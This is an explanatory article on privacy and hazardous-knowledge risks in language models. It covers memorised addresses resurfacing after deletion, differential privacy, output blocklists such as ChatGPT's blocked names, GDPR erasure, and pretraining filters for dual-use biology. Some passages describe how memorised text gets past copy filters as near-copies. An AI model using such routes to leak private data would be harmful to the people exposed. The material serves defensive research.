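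The researchers deleted every address the model had produced, fine-tuned the original GPT-2 XL on the remaining data and ran the same 25,000 prompts. The model no longer produced the deleted addresses, but it produced others that it had not produced before. The researchers deleted those too and repeated the procedure. By the fourth update, the prompts produced no more addresses.

The newly exposed addresses seem to have been nearly extractable from the start. Borkar and colleagues measured how predictable each address was to the first fine-tuned model. Addresses extracted in later rounds were about as predictable as those extracted immediately, and more predictable than those never extracted. Suppose a prompt leads the model to write "anna.", and the model assigns a slightly higher probability to "anna.berg" than to "anna.bell". Under greedy decoding, only Berg's address appears. If the developer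 deletes that address from the training data and retrains, the same prompt may produce Bell's.

That can't be the whole explanation, because removing addresses at random also led the retrained model to reveal new ones. The researchers removed a random 10% of the addresses, most of which had presumably never been extracted. Any change to the training data shifts the model's probabilities a little, which may be enough to make an address extractable if it nearly was before.

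Retraining can also change a model's output when the data stays the same, because calculations on graphics processors vary slightly from run to run. To rule this out, Borkar and colleagues trained five more models without deleting anything. In all five comparisons, the models trained after a deletion revealed more new addresses than these models did, whether the deletion was targeted or random.

Adding addresses to the training data also made other addresses easier to extract. The researchers trained ten models on growing shares of the addresses, from 10% to 100%, and this time sampled each token from several probable ones. The model trained on half of the addresses revealed 57, and the one trained on all of them revealed 283. Every model's training data included the first 10% of addresses, but adding the rest increased the number extracted from that group by a factor of up to about 7.5.

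Similar text later in training can also make it possible to extract an address that the model saw earlier. The researchers found 177 cases in which an address could be extracted only after further training. When they removed the later passages that contained the same names and repeated that stretch of training, the address became extractable in only 10 of those cases. Failing to extract personal data after pretraining is therefore weak evidence that it can't be extracted after fine-tuning, even if the fine-tuning data is harmless.

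Deletion on request works for the person who asks if the developer removes every copy of their data and retrains the model. The added risk falls on people who didn't request deletion. Checking only that the deleted address is gone will miss this risk, so the developer has to rerun the full test for everyone in the data. Even then, a clean result applies only to the prompts and settings tested, and Borkar and colleagues expect that different ones could reveal more.

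The experiments covered only email addresses and fine-tuning on a fairly small dataset. The effect may be weaker for phone numbers, which share less structure with one another than email addresses built from names do, but nobody seems to have tested this.

### Working out who wrote a text

A model can also reveal personal information that was never in its training data. Makhlouf and colleagues give the example of a post that complains about traffic near the Industrial Area roundabout and crowds before Maghrib, the Muslim sunset prayer. The writer has paid 28 for snacks and karak, a spiced tea popular in the Gulf, and remembers coming home from school in 2010 to watch the opening of the Asian Games. From this, a model can infer that the writer lives in Qatar, is probably Muslim and is about 28 to 33 years old. (The researchers also infer from the snacks that the writer is a man, which is a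 much weaker guess.)

They tested this ability on 525 synthetic conversations and found that larger models generally did better than smaller ones from the same family. People's real posts may contain fewer clues than these conversations. Models can also be wrong. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), six leading models misjudged authors' ages. That study used only three texts, chosen because the writing did not fit the stereotype for the author's age, so it doesn't show how often such mistakes happen.

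*Beyond PII* (2025) points out that masking place names is not enough, since a model can recognise a city from a landmark. Excluding training data doesn't help either, because the developer would have to keep the model from learning facts such as what people drink in Qatar or when the Asian Games took place. This problem accounts for only 5.8% of the published work, according to *Position* (2025), a paper on privacy risks beyond memorisation.

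### Differential privacy

All the filters and tests described so far depend on somebody recognising the private string. Differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced in 2006, limits how much any single piece of training text can affect the finished model, whether or not anyone knows that the text is private.

Let D and D′ be two training sets that differ in one piece of text, and let M be a training procedure that includes some randomness. The procedure is differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outcomes,

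Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

Epsilon (ε) limits how much one piece of text can raise the probability of any outcome. At ε = 0, the text can't raise the probability at all. At ε = 2, it can multiply the probability by up to about 7.4, and at ε = 10 by up to about 22,000. Delta (δ) is a small allowance for exceptions to this limit.

For example, if a phone number's area code is easy to guess, 8 million possibilities remain. Suppose a model trained without the number would produce it in reply to some prompt with probability 1 in 8 million. If one piece of the training text contains the number and ε is 2, the probability rises to at most about 7.4 in 8 million, or roughly 1 in 1.1 million.

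To achieve this, developers change how the model learns from each batch of text. The training program calculates the parameter adjustment that would reduce the model's error on each piece of text, and shrinks any adjustment that exceeds a fixed size. It then adds up the adjustments for the whole batch and adds random noise to the total. The model can still learn a pattern that appears in thousands of pieces of text, because their combined adjustments are large compared with the noise, but the noise obscures the effect of a phone number that appears in only one.

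Google used this method to train VaultGemma, an open-weight model with 1 billion parameters. *VaultGemma* (2025) reports an ε of at most 2 and a δ of at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰, with about 518,000 pieces of text combined in each training step. Google's researchers took about a million passages from the training data, gave the model 50 tokens from each and compared its continuation with the next 50. They detected no memorisation, even when they counted continuations with small differences as matches. Every ordinary Gemma model they tested had memorised some passages, although the newer ones had memorised less.

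The guarantee applies to one sequence of 1,024 tokens, not to one person. If the same phone number appears in k sequences, the limit on its probability grows to roughly e^(kε) times the original. In the example above, seven copies raise the limit to about 15%, and eight raise it above 100%, where it has no effect. Actual leakage is likely to be far below this worst case. But Google's sampling could include the same document up to seven times, so removing duplicates still matters.

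VaultGemma's privacy protection makes it much weaker than the ordinary Gemma 3 model of the same size. It answered 11.2% of questions correctly on TriviaQA, a general-knowledge test, compared with 39.8% for the Gemma 3 model. On a set of easy science questions, it scored 51.8% against 71.3%. Google estimates that it performs about as well overall as ordinary models from five years earlier.

Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, found that VaultGemma also makes more factual errors than Gemma 3. They had models write encyclopedia articles on scientific topics and checked each claim against the real Wikipedia article. The Wikipedia articles supported 39.5% of VaultGemma's claims and 50.4% of Gemma 3's. GPT-2 XL scored 39.1%, although it dates from 2019 and the Wikipedia articles were all written after 2020. When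 VaultGemma has failed to learn a fact, it often states something false instead of leaving the fact out.

In another experiment, Ramesh and colleagues trained GPT-2 on invented facts, such as the capitals of fictional countries, and varied how often each fact appeared. Without differential privacy, the model learned facts that appeared once in each of 15 passes through the data. With ε at 13 or below, it learned no facts, even those that appeared 60 times per pass. The tiny dataset makes differential privacy look worse than it would in a large training run, where bigger batches reduce the effect of the added noise. VaultGemma did learn some facts with ε at 2.

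Differential privacy limits how much any one short stretch of text can influence a model. This makes phone numbers harder to learn, but also little-known facts about rare diseases. It wouldn't keep a model from learning a subject such as virology, because thousands of papers teach the same material.

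## Blocking names and numbers in a model's output

If a test shows that a finished model can reproduce someone's phone number, the developer can remove the number from the training data and retrain. That is slow and expensive, and Borkar and colleagues found that it can expose other people's details. A quicker option is to leave the number in the weights and stop it from reaching users.

### Where a block can sit

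| Method | Where it operates | Who can remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern filter, which catches anything shaped like a phone number | A separate program that checks the model's text | Whoever runs the model |
| List of forbidden names or numbers | The same kind of program | Whoever runs the model |
| Block on known training passages | The software that picks each next token | Whoever runs the model |
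| Trained refusal | The model's weights | Anyone who can train the weights further |

Only OpenAI can remove any of these blocks from ChatGPT, but anyone who downloads an open-weight model can remove them from their copy. People who only have chat access can sometimes evade a block but can't remove it.

By 2021, OpenAI was planning a pattern filter for GPT-3's output, according to The Register's *What happens when your massive text-generating neural net starts spitting out people's* (2021). The filter would replace any realistic phone number with an obvious fake, such as 111-111-1111. Street addresses were harder to filter because they have no fixed structure.

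A filter of this kind catches memorised and invented numbers alike, and most of what it caught would probably have been invented. Ariel Herbert-Voss, who studied the problem, said at the time that GPT-2 and GPT-3 produced something resembling personal information in about 20% of direct requests. The Register also reported that only about 10% of the numbers were valid, and that attempts to get a specific person's number worked about 1% of the time.

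An output filter that blocks every phone number also blocks those of helplines and restaurants, just as masking every phone number in the training data removes them. But a developer can correct an output filter in an afternoon, while correcting a training filter requires retraining the model.

### The names that stopped ChatGPT

In late November 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT could not write the name "David Mayer". It stopped with an error message and ended the conversation. People soon found five more names with the same effect: Brian Hood, Jonathan Turley, Jonathan Zittrain, David Faber and Guido Scorza.

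Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024) attributes the errors to a hard-coded filter on the model's output. The names caused no errors in OpenAI's API, which lets other companies' programs use its models, or in its test site for developers. The models could therefore still write the names, and only the ChatGPT app blocked them.

Hood's name was probably the first on the list. He is an Australian mayor who had exposed corporate misconduct, and ChatGPT had generated false statements that he had gone to prison for bribery. He threatened to sue for defamation and gave OpenAI 28 days to act. In April 2023, OpenAI agreed to filter out the false statements. Turley, an American law professor, complained publicly that month. According to 404 Media, ChatGPT had generated a claim that he committed sexual harassment on a trip that never took place, and had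 cited a newspaper article that did not exist.

Scorza, then a board member of Italy's data-protection authority, had posted about how to ask OpenAI to delete his data. Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT’s Banned Names* suggests that OpenAI responded to the request by blocking his name. The reason Faber, a television presenter, was on the list is unknown.

Much of this is inference, as Techdirt points out, because OpenAI did not explain the list. It commented only on David Mayer, telling The Guardian that one of its tools had flagged the name by mistake. Legal trouble can't have been the only criterion, because ChatGPT answered normally when Ars Technica tried the name of Mark Walters, who had sued OpenAI for defamation in 2023.

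The filter matched the text of a name and could not tell which person a user meant. Hundreds or thousands of people may be called David Mayer, and a teacher with one in the class could not have used ChatGPT to sort the class list. A website owner could also exploit the filter by adding a blocked name to a page to stop ChatGPT from processing it.

After OpenAI lifted the block on David Mayer, ChatGPT replied that the name could refer to several people and asked for more context, according to Entrepreneur. The model produced this reply without a blocklist, and it was better than an error message.

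The block removed true as well as false information about the people OpenAI meant to protect. In *Ghosted by ChatGPT*, Turley (2024) complains that for more than a year, anyone who looked him up in ChatGPT got an error. He told 404 Media that OpenAI had never contacted him about it.

### Blocking as a form of erasure

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right to have a company correct false personal data about them and, in many circumstances, erase it. A company can do this in a customer database by changing or deleting a row, but a language model has no such row. Blocking the model's output doesn't change its weights.

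In April 2024, the Austrian privacy group noyb filed a complaint about OpenAI after ChatGPT kept getting a public figure's date of birth wrong. According to noyb, OpenAI said it could not correct the date, and could block it only by blocking everything else about the person too. OpenAI has since warned in its European privacy policy that it may be unable to correct some errors, and offered to remove the person's information from ChatGPT's output instead.

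In March 2025, noyb filed a second complaint, about a Norwegian man whom ChatGPT had falsely described as the murderer of two of his children. The answer included true details about his family and home town. By then ChatGPT could search the web and no longer repeated the story, but noyb argued that the false data might still be in the model and asked the Norwegian authority to order its removal.

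European authorities have not settled on one test for erasure. In a December 2024 opinion, the European Data Protection Board, which coordinates them, said that a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if the likelihood of extracting someone's data from it, or of getting that data in reply to ordinary queries, is insignificant. If a model fails this test, data-protection law can apply to the model itself as well as to its answers. The Board mentions output filters as a way to reduce the risk to individuals, but authorities can also order a developer to delete unlawfully used data or, in serious cases, the whole model.

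In its 2025 guidance, France's data protection authority, the CNIL, prefers retraining where that is proportionate and otherwise accepts output filters if they are robust. It favours general rules that limit personal data in answers over a blacklist of people who have complained. A blacklist requires the developer to keep a record of the names and numbers that people wanted removed.

The same rights apply to phone numbers. According to Radar Digital, the safety researcher Linda Petrini says that Fernando, the Spanish engineer, can ask Google and OpenAI to remove his number under the GDPR. A block would hide the number if the models memorised it. If a model generated it without having memorised it, there may be no stored record to erase, and a block is almost the only remedy the companies can offer him.

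### Scrambling the digits in GPT-2

A block applied outside the model doesn't help someone who wants to publish the weights. OpenMined's *Scrambling Memorized Info in GPT-2* describes an early attempt to solve this by changing the model itself so that it could no longer tell one group of digits from another.

GPT-2's vocabulary has single tokens for most three-digit numbers, with separate versions for starting and continuing a number. The model represents each token by an embedding, a list of numbers that it uses to read the token (the input embedding) and to score it as a possible next token (the output embedding). The developer, Nick Doiron, swapped the three-digit continuation tokens with other number tokens. He then gave all of them the same input and output embeddings as the token for "000".

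After the prompt "Call 202-", the altered model gave each of these tokens the same probability, so the digits it had memorised were no longer more likely than the others. But some prompts still produced four-digit endings, which the model assembled from two-digit tokens, and one produced "Call 202-9728–Dental". Doiron therefore merged the two-digit tokens as well and deleted the rules for joining digits into larger tokens.

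The change affected every number that used those tokens. Given "Congratulations! You won 1,", the model still completed a valid number, such as 1,000 points, but it now assigned the same probability to every three-digit ending, whereas the original would presumably have favoured round numbers. Because the input embeddings were identical too, the model would also have had trouble distinguishing 1,250 from 1,900 in its input. Doiron considered this a success, and it did meet his narrow aim. But he tried only a few prompts and did not measure the effect on dates, prices or arithmetic.

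He had rejected the even blunter option of disabling the three-digit continuation tokens altogether, which would have cut phone numbers short but also broken all numbers above 999. The published model still writes phone numbers, with random digits, so it can produce a stranger's number by chance.

Later methods, called unlearning algorithms, try to remove one fact or subject from the weights with less damage to the rest. They have their own problems with durability.

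### Copies with a few changes

Another approach is to compare the model's output with its training data and block any copied passage, without deciding in advance which passages are private. In *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) built such a filter and showed what gets past it.

MemFree decoding checks each token before adding it to the model's output. If the token would complete a ten-token sequence in an index of the training data, the software sets its probability to zero and picks another. The index is a Bloom filter, a compact data structure that never misses a stored sequence but occasionally flags one that isn't there. An index of repeated sequences in the Pile, which is about 800 gigabytes of text, took up 1.6 gigabytes.

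The block worked as designed, but the model still produced recognisable copies. It misspelled a word, changed the punctuation or wrote "&" for "and", then continued the memorised passage. Nobody had asked it to disguise the text. The software had ruled out the most probable token, and the next most probable was often a trivial variation. GitHub's Copilot, a programming assistant with a filter for copied code, also let through near-copies that differed in capital letters or spacing.

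Ippolito and colleagues also measured how much memorisation an exact comparison misses. They scored each output with BLEU, a measure of overlapping word sequences that runs from 0 to 1, and treated anything above 0.75 as a copy. In the worst case, this doubled the number of passages counted as memorised. The threshold is a judgement call, and they warn that a human reader might not regard every output above it as a copy.

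Many of the failures were lists of numbers, probably because changing one token in every ten can spoil one entry and leave the entries around it correct.

A single phone number can get past the filter even more easily. In GPT-2's vocabulary, 415-555-0124 takes about six tokens, so a ten-token match has to include some of the surrounding words, and the filter misses the number if the model puts it in a new sentence. In the main experiments, the index also held only sequences that appeared at least ten times in the Pile, which would leave out a number from one obscure page. Matching shorter sequences would catch more numbers but also block ordinary phrases.

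Later research has measured near-copies more precisely. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, calculate the probability that a model will continue a passage with the original text or something within a few edits of it. In one example, they gave the model Llama 1 13B the start of a passage from *The Great Gatsby*. The exact continuation had a probability of 0.1431, or about one in seven, and two near-copies had probabilities of 0.1477 and 0.0671. The chance of getting one of the three is

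0.1431 + 0.1477 + 0.0671 = 0.3579.

A filter that blocks only the exact text stops less than half of this. If the software then has the model try again until its answer passes, the near-copies become more likely, because they share the probability that the exact text has given up:

(0.1477 + 0.0671) / (1 − 0.1431) ≈ 0.25.

One attempt in four would therefore end in a near-copy that the filter accepts.

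A developer can't list all the near-copies in advance, because a 50-token passage has more than a trillion versions with at most two tokens replaced, given a vocabulary of 32,000. Cooper and colleagues avoid checking them all by following the 20 most probable continuations at each step. This gives a minimum estimate of the risk using about as much computation as 20 ordinary attempts, while random sampling could need around 100,000 attempts.

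With this method, they found that OLMo 2 32B, an open model, could reproduce 2.57% of the tested Wikipedia passages exactly or approximately, compared with 1.42% word for word. A passage counted if the model had at least a one in a thousand chance of producing it. For some passages, the probability was zero for the exact text but more than 0.85 when they included near-copies. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) also reports that many attempts researchers had counted as failures in earlier tests were near-verbatim copies.

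Approximate matching works well for long passages. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) accepts a near-copy as evidence only if it is long enough that coincidence is hardly plausible. A phone number is too short for that, and changing one digit makes it someone else's. A filter that blocked every number within one digit of a listed one would also block 86 other possible American numbers. The danger with prose is that the filter misses a near-copy, whereas the danger with a near-copy of a phone number is often that it reaches the wrong person.

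### A stranger's number for a company's

In June 2025, The Guardian reported that a man had asked WhatsApp's AI assistant for a rail company's helpline number and that it had given him a private individual's mobile number. Meta, which owns WhatsApp, said that the number was on that individual's website and had the same first five digits as the real helpline. The model may have memorised the mobile number, or it may have started the helpline's number correctly and got the rest wrong.

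The problem is older than chatbots. The Register (2021) reported that Hilary Mason, who ran a games start-up, had noticed GPT-2 end an invented crime story with a phone number for an Oregon police department. The number was real but belonged to a community centre. More recently, a software developer in Israel began to receive customer-service calls after Google's Gemini gave out his number. Gizmodo (2026) mentions his case in an article whose writer also got ChatGPT to produce the writer's own address and phone number. ChatGPT's answer was an ordinary privacy leak, because it linked the right person to the right number, whereas Gemini linked the developer's number to the wrong owner.

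The person who calls or writes can also be harmed. Pérez Colomé reports that one woman messaged Fernando on WhatsApp, thinking she was writing to a clinic, to ask about a laser treatment for menopause symptoms. Her message showed her name and photograph. Fernando blocked her and did not use the information, but a less scrupulous stranger might have used it.

Excluding data doesn't stop a model from inventing a phone number that belongs to a real person. A list of forbidden numbers blocks such a number only if it is already on the list. When someone complains that a model is giving out their number, the company can add it, but the model may then give out someone else's. To protect everyone in advance, the list would have to include every private number in the world, and the company would have to update it as people changed numbers.

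Sometimes the user supplies the number and the model wrongly confirms it. Willison (2024) describes a man who found a suspicious number for Facebook support through Google and asked Meta's assistant whether it was real. The assistant said it was, but the number belonged to a scammer. A filter on phone numbers might have hidden the digits in the reply, but it would have left the harmful claim that the number was "legitimate".

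### Looking the number up instead

Instead of using a blocklist, a developer can allow the assistant to give out only numbers from a verified directory, which lists numbers that businesses have confirmed as their own. When a user asks for a company's helpline, the language model interprets the question and writes the rest of the answer, but a program copies the number from the directory, so the model doesn't generate the digits. If the company has no entry, the assistant replies that it has no confirmed number.

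The same check would have helped the man with the fake Facebook number, because a program could have compared the number with Meta's published contacts and found no match. The check would also need an exception for numbers that users supply themselves, or the assistant could not help someone format an address book.

An ordinary web search is a weaker safeguard because the page it finds may be wrong. Seer Interactive's *AI Models Provide Incorrect Phone Numbers 36% of the Time* describes a marketing agency's test of seven AI models with 178 questions about brands. The models gave a number for 91% of the questions, and 64% matched the brand's own customer-service page. Third-party sites made up 59% of the sources they cited, and numbers on those sites can be out of date or planted by scammers.

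Those figures need some caution. The agency reports 68% accuracy for the least accurate model but only 64% overall, so it may have calculated the two differently. A number that isn't on the customer-service page can also be a genuine line to another department. Still, the test suggests that where an assistant gets a number matters at least as much as whether it searches.

No one appears to have published a comparison of assistants with and without a verified directory. The directory would also contain errors, such as numbers listed under the wrong one of two similarly named companies or numbers that businesses have given up. Fernando has had his number since 2021 and suspects it once belonged to a company. If he is right, an outdated directory could have led to the same calls, so businesses would have to reconfirm their entries regularly.

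## Filtering a whole subject out of the training text

An output block that matches strings can't cover a whole subject, because no single string identifies one. Dual-use virology appears in research papers, lecture notes, exam questions and forum answers, mostly in words that doctors and vaccine makers also use. To train a model without this knowledge, a developer has to sort hundreds of millions of documents into those that teach the subject and those that don't.

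Before EleutherAI published *Deep Ignorance* with the UK AI Security Institute in August 2025 (revised February 2026), several large developers had mentioned this kind of filtering, but none had explained in any detail what they removed, how they found it or whether it worked.

### A keyword list and a classifier

EleutherAI tried to remove the knowledge behind WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test of dual-use biology that researchers use as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. EleutherAI used 24,453 papers on the test's topics as examples of what to remove and 66,360 papers on general biology as examples of what to keep. The test's makers share both collections.

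The full pipeline has four steps:

1. Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, read 15,231 of the 24,453 papers and listed technical terms that rarely appear in ordinary text.
2. The same model checked each term for relevance to biological risk. EleutherAI then dropped terms that were too common in general biology, which left a blocklist of 6,178. It includes "filoviruses" and "viral assembly", but also "bioinformatics".
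3. A program searches every training document for these terms and keeps any document that contains fewer than two.
4. A classifier reads the remaining documents in chunks and estimates the probability that each chunk contains the target knowledge. If any chunk scores above 0.0105, the pipeline drops the whole document.

The classifier is a fine-tuned version of ModernBERT-Large, a small language model built for this kind of sorting. The knowledge in research papers can also appear on the web in other forms, so EleutherAI had a language model rewrite the papers as lectures, articles and exams, and added ordinary web pages labelled by Llama to the training data.

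The "strong" filter skips the fourth step and removes every document the blocklist catches. It removed 8.42% of the 410 million pretraining documents (about 35 million) and 9.36% of the mid-training documents. The "weak" filter treats the pretraining documents the same way but uses the classifier on the mid-training documents, and it removed 4.96% of those.

Filtering was cheap. The keyword search runs on ordinary processors and costs next to nothing. Even the most expensive version, which used the classifier in both stages, needed only 0.83% as much computation as training the model:

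2.62 × 10^20 / 3.14 × 10^22 ≈ 0.0083.

The blocklist also flagged too many documents. On a labelled test set, it caught 98% of the documents with the target knowledge, but only 44% of those it flagged had any. Its precision on the real corpus was probably much lower. With the classifier's threshold at 0.5, EleutherAI's full pipeline removed 0.94% of the pretraining documents, about one in nine of those the blocklist alone would have removed.

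At the cautious threshold of 0.0105, the classifier wrongly removed a news report on oil prices during the Omicron wave, a Wikipedia article about a college basketball tournament that Covid had cut short, and a programmer's question about protecting compiled code from reverse engineering. EleutherAI chose to remove too much rather than too little, and expects better classifiers to make fewer such mistakes.

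### Measuring ignorance

EleutherAI trained each 6.9-billion-parameter model from scratch on 550 billion tokens. The filtered models repeated a little of their text to reach that total, so a shorter training run can't explain a lower score. None of the models were trained to refuse requests, so a model that answers wrongly is not refusing to give the right answer.

| Test | No filter | Strong filter | Weak filter |
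|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP-Bio, all questions | 52.8% | 39.9% | 41.2% |
| WMDP-Bio, guessable questions only | 73.3% | 49.1% | 56.8% |
| WMDP-Bio, guessable questions removed | 43.2% | 34.7% | 33.9% |
| WMDP-Bio, options hidden | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% |
| MMLU (57 school and university subjects) | 44.9% | 43.2% | 44.8% |
| Average of four general tests, including MMLU | 56.1% | 55.5% | 57.9% |

Each WMDP-Bio question has four options, so random guessing scores 25%. The filtered models' higher scores in the first row may overstate how much dual-use biology they still knew, because a test-taker can do well without knowing any. Always picking the longest option scores 46%, and three other language models scored between 50% and 55% when EleutherAI gave them the options without the questions.

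All three of those models got the same 405 questions right. Had they guessed at random, all three would have been right on only about 20 of the 1,273 questions. EleutherAI set the 405 aside and kept the other 868 as a stricter test. This probably removed some questions that test real knowledge, along with those that can be answered by tricks. For example, one of the 405 is about an influenza virus enzyme. Its correct option is the longest, but it also describes the enzyme accurately enough that a virologist would recognise it without seeing the question.

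Another version of the test never shows the four answers together, so the model can't compare them. The tester calculates the probability the model assigns to each answer as a continuation of the question, adjusts for length, and counts the most probable answer as the model's choice. Questions with options such as "both A and D" don't work in this format, and removing them leaves 1,076 questions.

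With that many questions, random guessing would score between about 22% and 28% in 95% of attempts. Both filtered models scored in that range, so their results on this test don't distinguish them from a model that knows nothing about the subject. On the 868 ordinary multiple-choice questions, they beat guessing by about half as much as the unfiltered model did.

EleutherAI suspects that the filtered models were still using tricks that its clean-up had missed. It gave a filtered and an unfiltered model extra practice with multiple-choice questions, and both improved by about two points. This ruled out the explanation that filtering had left the models unused to the format. However, the version with hidden options may be too hard to detect partial knowledge. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a stronger model of similar size, scored 65% on the 868 questions but only 46% with the options hidden. The filter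 probably removed between half and nearly all of what the test can measure.

Filtering barely reduced general knowledge. MMLU scores fell by 1.7 points with the strong filter and 0.1 points with the weak one. Part of the larger drop may be intended, since MMLU includes virology. For the weak filter, EleutherAI replaced the documents removed from the mid-training data with others that the blocklist had flagged but the classifier had cleared, which kept the amount of science about the same.

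The filter had an unusual advantage. The blocklist came from a collection that includes papers used to write the WMDP-Bio questions, so EleutherAI had a guide to what the test covered. A developer worried about a danger that nobody has catalogued would first have to compile such a collection. The scores also measure only the knowledge stored in the models' weights, and the filtered models did well when given the relevant abstract.

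### Anthropic's smaller drop

Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, describe a similar experiment at Anthropic with a wider target: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They compared several ways of scoring documents, from a list of dangerous names to a prompt that asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet to judge each text. They rated most of these by F1, which combines precision P and recall R into one number:

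F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

Claude scored highest, at 0.96, but was too expensive to run on a whole pretraining corpus. A much smaller fine-tuned model, which scored 0.94, did the filtering.

Chen and colleagues also tried a two-step filter that combined the small model with Claude. It should have been more accurate, but a model trained on the text it kept did slightly better on the weapons questions than one trained on unfiltered text. They had rated the classifiers on synthetic documents, and they suspect that real web pages differ too much from those documents for the ratings to hold.

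With the small classifier alone, accuracy on the weapons questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, with a margin of 0.4 points on each figure. Anthropic describes this as a 33% reduction because it counts only the part of the score above random guessing:

(33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) ≈ 0.33.

The same calculation for EleutherAI's strong filter, on all the WMDP-Bio questions, gives 46%. The comparison is loose because the two projects used different models and sets of questions. Anthropic's unfiltered model also scored less than nine points above guessing, so its score had little room to fall. An experiment on a model that weak can't show how the same filter would affect one that is good at the subject.

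At its chosen filtering threshold, Anthropic found no significant drop in performance on prose, code, mathematics, general knowledge, or ordinary chemistry and biology. When the researchers filtered too aggressively, performance on chemistry and biology fell most.

### A few words of French

EleutherAI and Anthropic both removed whole documents. Rathi and Radford argue for removing individual tokens instead, partly because GPT-2 learned some basic French from English training documents. A few of those documents contained a short French quotation, and a filter for French documents would have kept them.

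Medical text is scattered in the same way. Rathi and Radford worked with FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. According to their classifier, only about 23% of the documents had no medical tokens, and 37% were more than one-tenth medical. The remaining 40% or so had a little medical text, perhaps a sentence about food poisoning in an article on growing vegetables. A document filter must either keep that whole article, including the medical sentence, or remove it all, including the text about vegetables.

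Their own document classifier flagged 18% of the documents, and only half the tokens in these were medical. If 100 documents had 1,000 tokens each, the document filter would delete 18,000 tokens, of which 9,000 were not medical. It would also leave in the medical tokens from the other 82 documents.

Filtering by token requires a label for every token, and nobody has a large corpus with such labels. Rathi and Radford produced them with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a language model's internal activity into thousands of features, many of which respond to a recognisable topic. They used Claude to identify 600 features related to medicine. They labelled a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two of these, then extended the label to neighbouring tokens that activated any of the 600, so that it covered all of "insert the catheter" and not just the last word.

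Running this procedure on the whole corpus would have cost too much, so the researchers trained a small classifier on a labelled sample. The classifier reads text in both directions, because the words after "virus" may show whether the sentence is about influenza or computers.

They tried two ways of handling the flagged tokens. One is the loss masking that Tyagi and colleagues used for private strings, which keeps the token in the text but leaves it out of the loss. The other also replaces the token with a placeholder. In "she took ibuprofen for her headache", a model trained with masking still gets "ibuprofen" as input and may learn that it often comes before "headache". With replacement, the drug's name is never in the input, but the model has to learn English from sentences with missing words.

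### What a 7,000-fold slowdown means

Rathi and Radford trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. In the largest model, they report that replacing medical tokens caused a 7,000-fold "compute slowdown" on medical text, compared with about 30-fold for document filtering.

This does not mean that the model knows 7,000 times less medicine. To calculate the slowdown, the researchers first trained unfiltered models of different sizes and plotted each one's loss on medical articles against the computation used to train it. They then took the loss of a filtered model and read off how much computation an unfiltered model would need to do equally well:

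slowdown = computation used for the filtered model / computation an unfiltered model needs for the same loss.

Model sizes are easier to picture. The researchers gave larger models proportionally more text, so computation grew roughly with the square of the number of parameters. Dividing 1.8 billion by the square root of the slowdown therefore gives the approximate size of an equally good unfiltered model:

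1.8 billion / √7,000 ≈ 22 million parameters (token replacement)

1.8 billion / √30 ≈ 330 million parameters (document filtering).

By this rough estimate, the token-filtered model predicts medical text about as well as an unfiltered model one-eightieth its size. The smallest model in the main series had 61 million parameters, so the exact figure of 7,000 may depend on extrapolating beyond the measurements. The gap between the two methods is too wide for any resulting error to change their ranking.

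The slowdown multiples are so large because loss falls slowly as computation grows. Loss roughly follows a power law, L = a × C^(−α), where C is the amount of computation. If α were 0.05 (an invented value), a 7,000-fold slowdown would correspond to a loss 56% higher than the unfiltered model's, and a 30-fold slowdown to a loss 19% higher.

Both kinds of filtering had a greater effect on larger models. Increasing a model's size improves its knowledge of medicine much less when the training text is filtered. Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse, because a sufficiently capable model might learn a subject from the few passages the filter misses. Their largest model is tiny by current standards. EleutherAI's models are larger but all the same size, so they can't be used to test how the effect changes with size.

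Loss also somewhat overstates how well this method works. Training never rewarded the model for predicting medical tokens, so it will predict them badly whatever it has learned about medicine. The researchers therefore also tested their largest models on two medical exams, and the filtered ones scored close to random guessing. Token filtering slightly lowered scores in biology but had no effect on other subjects.

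The models' written answers to common health questions were also much worse. With token filtering, correctness fell by a factor of 10 to 20, as judged by Claude Sonnet 4. When asked how adults usually get botulism, the unfiltered model correctly answered that it comes from contaminated food. The document-filtered model also gave food as the source but named the wrong microbes. The model trained with loss masking listed bullying, peer pressure and social media as the causes.

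Medicine was a stand-in for weapons, because models this small know too little about weapons for anyone to measure a drop. One difference that could matter is that medical text is plentiful, which gives a classifier many examples to learn from, whereas text on how to make a pathogen more dangerous is rare. Filtering out the rarer subject would remove less of the training text, but each missed document would be a larger share of what remains on that subject.

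The researchers also had to decide what counted as medicine. They classed virology and human physiology as medical, but not psychiatry, public health or pregnancy. Mistakes in this classification would have worse consequences if the subject being filtered were hazardous.

### Choosing a threshold

A classifier gives each token or document a probability, and the developer sets the probability above which the filter removes the text. Suppose the developer wants to remove a corpus's 100 million tokens of medicine and keep its 50 million tokens of biology. The figures in this table are invented.

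| Remove tokens scoring above | Medicine removed | Medicine left | Biology removed | Biology left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 70 million | 30 million | 1 million | 49 million |
| 0.5 | 90 million | 10 million | 5 million | 45 million |
| 0.1 | 99 million | 1 million | 20 million | 30 million |

Lowering the threshold from 0.9 to 0.5 removes another 20 million tokens of medicine and 4 million tokens of biology. Lowering it to 0.1 removes only 9 million more tokens of medicine, but 15 million more of biology. The amount of biology lost per token of medicine removed rises from 0.2 tokens to about 1.7, because the remaining medicine is the part that looks most like biology.

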